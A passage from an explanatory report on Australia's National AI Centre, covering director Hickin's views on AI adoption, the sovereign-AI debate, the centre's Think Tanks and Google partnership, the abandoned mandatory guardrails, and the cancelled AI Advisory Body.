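Hickin told Place that he took the job because the centre "wasn't really communicating with Australians about AI" and had concentrated too much on risks and rules and too little on opportunity. He wanted to rebalance the conversation, and he called himself a tech optimist.

That is a little unfair to Solar, who had also promoted AI to business. More than 190 start-ups applied for her AI Sprint, according to Startup Daily, and the winner, Dragonfly Thinking, received about $300,000 in support. The two directors differ mostly in emphasis.

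His main argument about risk is that precautions should be proportionate. He told Place that a farmer who uses AI to plan feed, water and seasonal staff does not face an existential risk or a national security incident, and should not have to prepare for one. He thought bias, harm to disadvantaged communities and the flattening of cultures were probably more real concerns than human extinction, and he said First Nations organisations' control of their data was still an unsolved problem. He added that not taking up AI's opportunities was probably a bigger risk, but gave no evidence for this.

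The example is right about the farmer, but how dangerous the underlying systems are depends on what their developers build and what other people do with them. The centre's own implementation guidance is more cautious, describing the most advanced general-purpose systems as "not fully understood, even by their developers" and giving the example of a chatbot that could write malware and break into critical systems on its own. Advice to small businesses can reasonably leave out such risks, since a small business can do little about them, but a government has to consider them.

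When Hickin was appointed, Information Age asked him whether he supported European-style AI laws, and he declined to comment. A year earlier, at a roundtable in Malaysia, he had said that AI needed both flexibility and guardrails to protect society.

In the launch article for ai.gov.au, Hickin wrote that, from what the centre had heard from industry, uncertainty about the right level of governance was one of the biggest obstacles to adoption. The survey only partly supports him. A business that distrusts AI's decisions might change its mind if it knew which safeguards to use, but one that prefers to make its own decisions might not. Better governance advice will not persuade the 54% who see no use for AI. They need convincing examples from businesses like theirs, which the website also offers. The organisations that talk to the centre are probably further along than those that have never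 considered AI, and so more likely to have run into questions of governance.

### Using AI or building it

Hickin's most disputed position is that Australia's advantage lies in applying AI to industries where it has unusual data and expertise, not in trying to match OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In an interview published in March in SmartCompany's *Neural Notes* (2026), he named agriculture, medicine and biochemistry, and mining. Mining companies, for example, hold decades of geological surveys, and farms produce data on soil, weather and yields. Hickin wanted Australian firms to turn this knowledge into products they could sell to the world.

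The column raised two difficulties. If foreign companies own the models and the platforms, they may also take much of the profit. Large incumbents also hold most of the best data, so a start-up with a good idea may not be able to get them. A third difficulty is that agriculture, the first industry on Hickin's list, is among the slowest to adopt AI, according to the centre's survey. That could mean the opportunity there is large, or that the data are harder to use than he suggests.

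Others want Australia to build much more of the technology itself. Sue Keay, director of the UNSW AI Institute, argued in NSSN's *Australia at the AI crossroads* that it was dangerous to treat AI as something to buy "off the shelf", because it is infrastructure that the economy and national security will depend on. In October 2026, local technology companies and AI experts told a parliamentary committee that the government must build domestic capability from the ground up and not rely solely on American companies training their models in Australia (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). They urged the government to buy from local firms in the national interest, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Some of these witnesses sell AI to government and would gain from such a policy.

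The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Hickin was talking about where Australia can earn money and the witnesses about what it would lose if it depended on others. Hickin is probably right that Australia has a better chance of leading in mining software than in frontier models. But a mining company that built an excellent product on an American model could still be in trouble if the supplier raised its price or withdrew access. Domestic capability could mean local computing power, smaller models, or enough skilled people to run and adapt models that others have released, and would not require an Australian rival to OpenAI.

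The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in November 2026. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee supported data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, with some computing capacity reserved for domestic use and conditions on the companies training the models. Reserved capacity would meet part of the witnesses' demand, but training a model in Australia does not by itself give Australians control of it. In Dynamic Business's *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, technology executives said the recommendations were a solid start if the government acted on them. It is not clear whether Hickin or his department gave evidence to the committee.

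### One office among several

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the *National AI Plan* in December 2025, and it sets the centre's present task. Its three goals are to capture the opportunity through infrastructure, local capability and investment, to spread the benefits, and to keep Australians safe. Hickin's clearest responsibility falls under the second goal. The law firm Bird & Bird explained in *A New Era for AI Governance in Australia* that the government was consolidating its support for small businesses and not-for-profits within the National AI Centre. Hickin's partnerships with a charity and a bank closely fit that work.

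The Australian AI Safety Institute, also inside the department, is responsible for much of the safety work. Tim Ayres, by then the industry minister, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced it in November 2025, during the centre's National AI Week. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* lists its tasks as assessing new AI capabilities, publishing research, working with regulators and advising where laws need to change. Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025) put its funding at $29.9 million. The ministers named the centre as one of its partners, and Place reported that the two would work together to teach Australians about AI risks.

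Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up the Office of AI in his own department on 15 July 2026 to coordinate new Australian Standards for AI, which he expected parliament to pass into law in early 2027. Under the rules Albanese, Ayres and Charlton set out in *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. They also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page lists Hickin's department as a partner but does not mention the National AI Centre.

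Hickin remains outside the main legislative work on AI. The mandatory guardrails were dropped, and the binding rules now in preparation mainly cover data centres, model training and copyright. His centre's guidance on using AI is still voluntary. He was still publishing as executive director in late August 2026, and no change to his post had been publicly reported by early December.

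## The expert groups that advised the centre and the government

Under Solar, the National AI Centre's own volunteer expert groups, the Think Tanks, advised it on helping businesses use AI. From February 2024, a temporary panel of other experts, the AI Expert Group, advised the industry minister and his department on how to regulate AI. The government planned to follow it with a permanent AI Advisory Body but cancelled that body before appointing anyone.

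### The Think Tanks

The centre named the leaders of three Think Tanks in July 2022 and scheduled their first meetings for August.

| Think Tank | Leader | Members, with the leader | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at Scale | Aurelie Jacquet, a lawyer who works on international AI standards | 17 | Help businesses get from pilot projects to full production |
| Diversity and Inclusion in AI | Didar Zowghi, a software engineering researcher at Data61 | 19 | Bring a wider range of people into AI work and make AI systems inclusive |
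| Responsible AI | Judy Slatyer, a former chief executive of the Australian Red Cross | 20 | Supply principles, tools and practices that businesses can use |

The membership lists that Trend (2022) published in August include academics, start-up founders, bankers and public servants. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, sat on the Responsible AI group, and Kate Bower of the consumer organisation CHOICE sat on the diversity group. Among technology suppliers, Google and Amazon Web Services each had an employee in all three groups, and Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, Dell and Salesforce had one person each.

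The August lists include neither a trade union nor the Business Council of Australia, although according to Trend's *Leaders appointed for National AI Centre Think Tanks* (2022), published a month earlier, members were to come from workers' rights organisations and the Business Council.

The groups' leaders had different aims. Jacquet thought every organisation experimenting with AI held "a piece of the puzzle", but that people from different professions could not yet discuss AI properly. She said in Trend's *Think Tank to help Australian business scale AI* (2022) that a lawyer, a data scientist and an ethicist would each define fairness differently, so she wanted her members to act as translators. Zowghi argued in Donnellan's *AI Think Tanks to explore diversity and inclusion in Australian AI* (2022) that people with different life experiences had to take part at every stage, because testing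 and expertise alone would not make a system inclusive.

The clearest published evidence of the groups' work is the definition in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (Zowghi and da Rimini, 2023), which describes its subject as the inclusion of people with diverse attributes and perspectives in an AI system's data, development, operation and governance. Zowghi and da Rimini also give practical guidelines, such as advising developers to watch for changes of setting. For example, a medical system trained in big-city hospitals may fail in a small rural one, where staff have different training and enter data differently. They also warn against treating a team member from a minority as a substitute for consulting that minority.

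The two researchers showed a draft of the definition and framework to the diversity Think Tank and an industry organisation, and used their feedback. The Think Tank, which one of the researchers led, was therefore reviewing Data61's work. The review may have improved the guidelines, but the guidelines are weak evidence of what the volunteers contributed.

In 2023, a single group called Scaling Responsible AI replaced the three. Slatyer chaired it, and its first meeting was due that September. The name combined the subjects of her old group and Jacquet's but left out diversity and inclusion. CSIRO wrote that the new group would build on the "success and impact" of the earlier ones, but gave no examples of either.

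### Google and the Responsible AI Network

Google became the centre's first founding partner in 2022. Brookes reports in *Google made founding partner of CSIRO's National AI Centre* that CSIRO's chief executive announced the partnership at a business summit with Melanie Silva, Google's managing director for Australia and New Zealand. The two organisations had signed a five-year research deal the year before. Silva said Google's engineers and researchers would work with CSIRO to take AI to industry. A page title listed under CSIRO's *National Artificial Intelligence Centre* shows that the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy research group, also became a partner.

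Founding partners could also influence which projects the centre took on. Organisations that wanted to work with it sent in proposals, and a panel of CSIRO staff and outsiders reviewed them. CSIRO's *Privacy Policy for collaboration with NAIC* says the outsiders would come from the founding partners, the Responsible AI Think Tank and the AI Industry Forum. Google was therefore eligible to help judge other organisations' proposals to a centre it partly funded. The policy doesn't name the panel members, so it is unclear whether a Google employee ever served on the panel.

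In the Responsible AI Network, which Husic and the centre launched on 16 March 2023, experts advised businesses rather than the centre or the government. CSIRO's *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (2023) lists nine initial "Knowledge Partners", including Standards Australia, the Ethics Centre, Gradient Institute, CEDA and three industry associations. The partners were to provide guidance and training on law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology.

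Solar described the need for such help in her talk to the Royal Society of New South Wales. She said that more than 74% of organisations worldwide did not check their data for quality or bias, and that more than 65% did not check for drift, which is a gradual change in a model's performance or in the data it receives. She gave no source for either figure. If they were roughly right, many organisations were skipping basic maintenance that a network of this sort could help them carry out.

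The last Think Tank probably ended when the centre moved to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July 2024, though nobody seems to have announced it. The department's *Australian Government response* (2026) to a Senate inquiry into AI describes the centre's training, templates and partnerships in detail but mentions no advisory group. It also omits the Responsible AI Network, although the network lasted long enough for the AI Adopt centres of 2024 to join it.

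### The AI Expert Group and the mandatory guardrails

The AI Expert Group had 12 members and a much narrower task. It first met on 2 February 2024, and Husic announced it shortly afterwards in *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). Its terms of reference, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), were to advise the department on "options for mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. The group did not advise the National AI Centre, which was still part of CSIRO.

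Three of the 12 had been on the Think Tanks: Jacquet, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, and Ed Santow, who co-founded the Human Technology Institute. Another member, Bill Simpson-Young, ran Gradient Institute. The rest included Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist; a barrister who specialises in intellectual property; and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. Husic did not describe any member as currently working at a technology company, a marked difference from the Think Tanks. This was a sensible choice for a panel on regulation, though it left out the businesses that would have to comply.

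The government published its proposal for mandatory guardrails in September 2024, on the same day as the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. According to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024), the department developed the proposal in consultation with the Expert Group. It included a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails covering a system from design to use, and several legal options for enforcing them. Unlike the voluntary standard, the guardrails would have been binding on both the companies that supply high-risk AI and the organisations that use it.

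Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister in May 2025. Later that year the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory agency, urged ministers to pause the guardrails and to treat new AI laws as a "last resort". It estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade. That figure does not measure what the guardrails would cost, so it does not by itself show that they were not worth having. Gradient Institute objected that the commission was applying conventional principles of governance to AI. The National AI Plan of December 2025 followed the commission's advice and relied on existing law.

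Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, complained in 2026 that the government had abandoned the proposal "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. Startup Daily reported that Ayres told senators existing laws already apply to harms from AI and that regulators enforce them. They do apply, but Fraser's point is that the plan never dealt with the consultation's finding that they were inadequate.

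### The advisory body that never met

The AI Advisory Body was meant to continue the Expert Group's work permanently, with independent advice from academics, industry and civil society. The May 2024 budget funded both the body and the reshaped centre from the same $21.6 million. The ABC News report *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* (Evans, 2026) therefore overstates the body's share when it calls it a "$21.6 million AI Advisory Body".

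The timetable soon slipped. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Ministerial Submissions from DISR Science and Technology Group to Minister for Industry* (2024) lists a paper for Husic on the selection process on 3 June 2024 and another, "with amended timeframe", on 25 June. The department then narrowed 275 applicants to 12 nominees. By February 2025 Husic had asked the 12 for the documents needed to appoint them. They heard little more for six months, during which a federal election took place and Ayres replaced Husic.

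Press accounts disagree about when the body was cancelled. Information Age put it in late 2025, and Fraser in February 2026. The best evidence is an email quoted by Evans, in which an adviser to Ayres asked the department on 7 August 2025 when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". Ayres had therefore decided by then, and the later dates are when other people found out.

The department proposed telling everyone who had applied. Ayres's office agreed to letters for the 12 nominees but told officials not to write to the more than 260 unsuccessful applicants. An adviser suggested dealing with any enquiries case by case. The nominees received an email saying the decision was no reflection on them.

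The public learned of it four months later. The department confirmed in a written answer to Liberal senator Jane Hume that the appointments would not proceed. Hawke (2025) publicised the answer for the opposition on 9 December in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI*. The National AI Plan, released a week earlier, did not mention the body.

On 3 February 2026 the Senate ordered Ayres to table documents about it by 25 February (Australian Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2026). Evans reported on the emails a day before the deadline. Information Age reported that the selection process cost $188,337 for advertising, recruitment, background checks and advice on keeping the process fair. A letter from Ayres responding to the order is dated 1 April, five weeks after the deadline (Australian Senate, *Documents presented out of sitting*, 2026).

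The sum is small by government standards. Losing the nominees probably mattered more, since the department had already found 12 people willing to advise it.

### Why the government changed its mind

A spokesperson for Ayres said the body had been "superseded by a more dynamic and responsive approach". The Australian AI Safety Institute would be able to test AI systems and advise on gaps in regulation as they appeared, instead of relying "solely" on outside experts.

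The dates fit this explanation poorly. Ayres had decided by 7 August 2025, but the government did not announce the institute until late November. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a submission to ministers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the planned date as 25 November, although Evans put the announcement in December. In the August talking points, as the press reported them, officials were to blame the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and point to economic roundtables and the Productivity Commission's inquiries as sources of advice. None of the reported lines mention an institute. Ministers may already have been planning one privately, but they did not give it as the reason at the time.

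The assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, made a broader case in a 2025 speech, saying the government did not want to "create a single agency responsible for AI" and preferred to make every existing agency responsible for it. This is a reasonable argument against a central AI regulator, but it has little bearing on an advisory body, which would have had no authority over any agency.

Critics mostly objected to the loss of outside advice. Startup Daily noted that the institute would have no standing group of external experts. Independent senator David Pocock accused the government of repeating "industry lines" and urged ministers to listen to independent researchers and civil society. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, worried instead that business had lost its forum while unions gained influence. Fraser wanted the institute to have more money, more independence and stronger powers.

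Ayres defended the arrangement at a Senate hearing in 2026. AAP's *AI on a budget* quotes him as having "no apprehensions" about the department's capacity to give him "frank and fearless advice". He said the British and Canadian institutes are also within government departments. Charlton said the institute could "tap into" expertise from overseas, the technology industry, business and unions.

The public seldom sees what officials tell the minister, though their advice may well be frank. The department withheld parts of its submission on the institute when it released the document under freedom of information law. Outside experts can object openly, as Walsh did when he told ABC Radio National that he feared Australia would repeat the mistakes it had made with social media. Walsh had served on the earlier Expert Group, although Evans described him as a member of the scrapped body.

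The institute and the advisory body would also have done different work, so the government could have had both. Testing can show that a model helps people write malicious software, but not how much of that risk the public should accept or who should pay for the precautions. On those questions, a minister benefits from hearing from people who do not work for him.

The advisory body would have been less independent than some of its supporters implied, because the minister was to appoint its members and the department was to house it. The government also dropped the guardrails despite the Expert Group's outside advice.

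### The forums that exist now

Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister, chairs the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, where unions, employers and government discuss AI's effects on jobs. The Australian Government's *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum* lists 11 other members from 29 April 2026, including the union leader Sally McManus and Innes Willox of the Australian Industry Group. The forum belongs to the employment portfolio and has no stated role in advising the National AI Centre.

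The Attorney-General's Department consults the creative, media and technology industries through a Copyright and AI Reference Group, which doesn't advise the centre either. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the group's recent discussions covered licences for using creative work in AI, the copyright status of material made with AI, and a possible small claims process for minor infringements.

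The centre now works with outside organisations mainly through partnerships to deliver services. In 2026 it became principal sponsor of an industry partnership run by Stone & Chalk, the start-up organisation that Solar now leads. The four largest banks and the payments company Cuscal are founding partners. Gradient Institute, CEDA and the Australian Information Industry Association, all original partners in the Responsible AI Network, are taking part. The partners say they aim to strengthen Australian AI capability and connect innovation with adoption. The partnership may give Hickin useful contacts, but it is not a panel appointed to question his plans. The government's 2026 account of the centre lists no standing expert group with that task.
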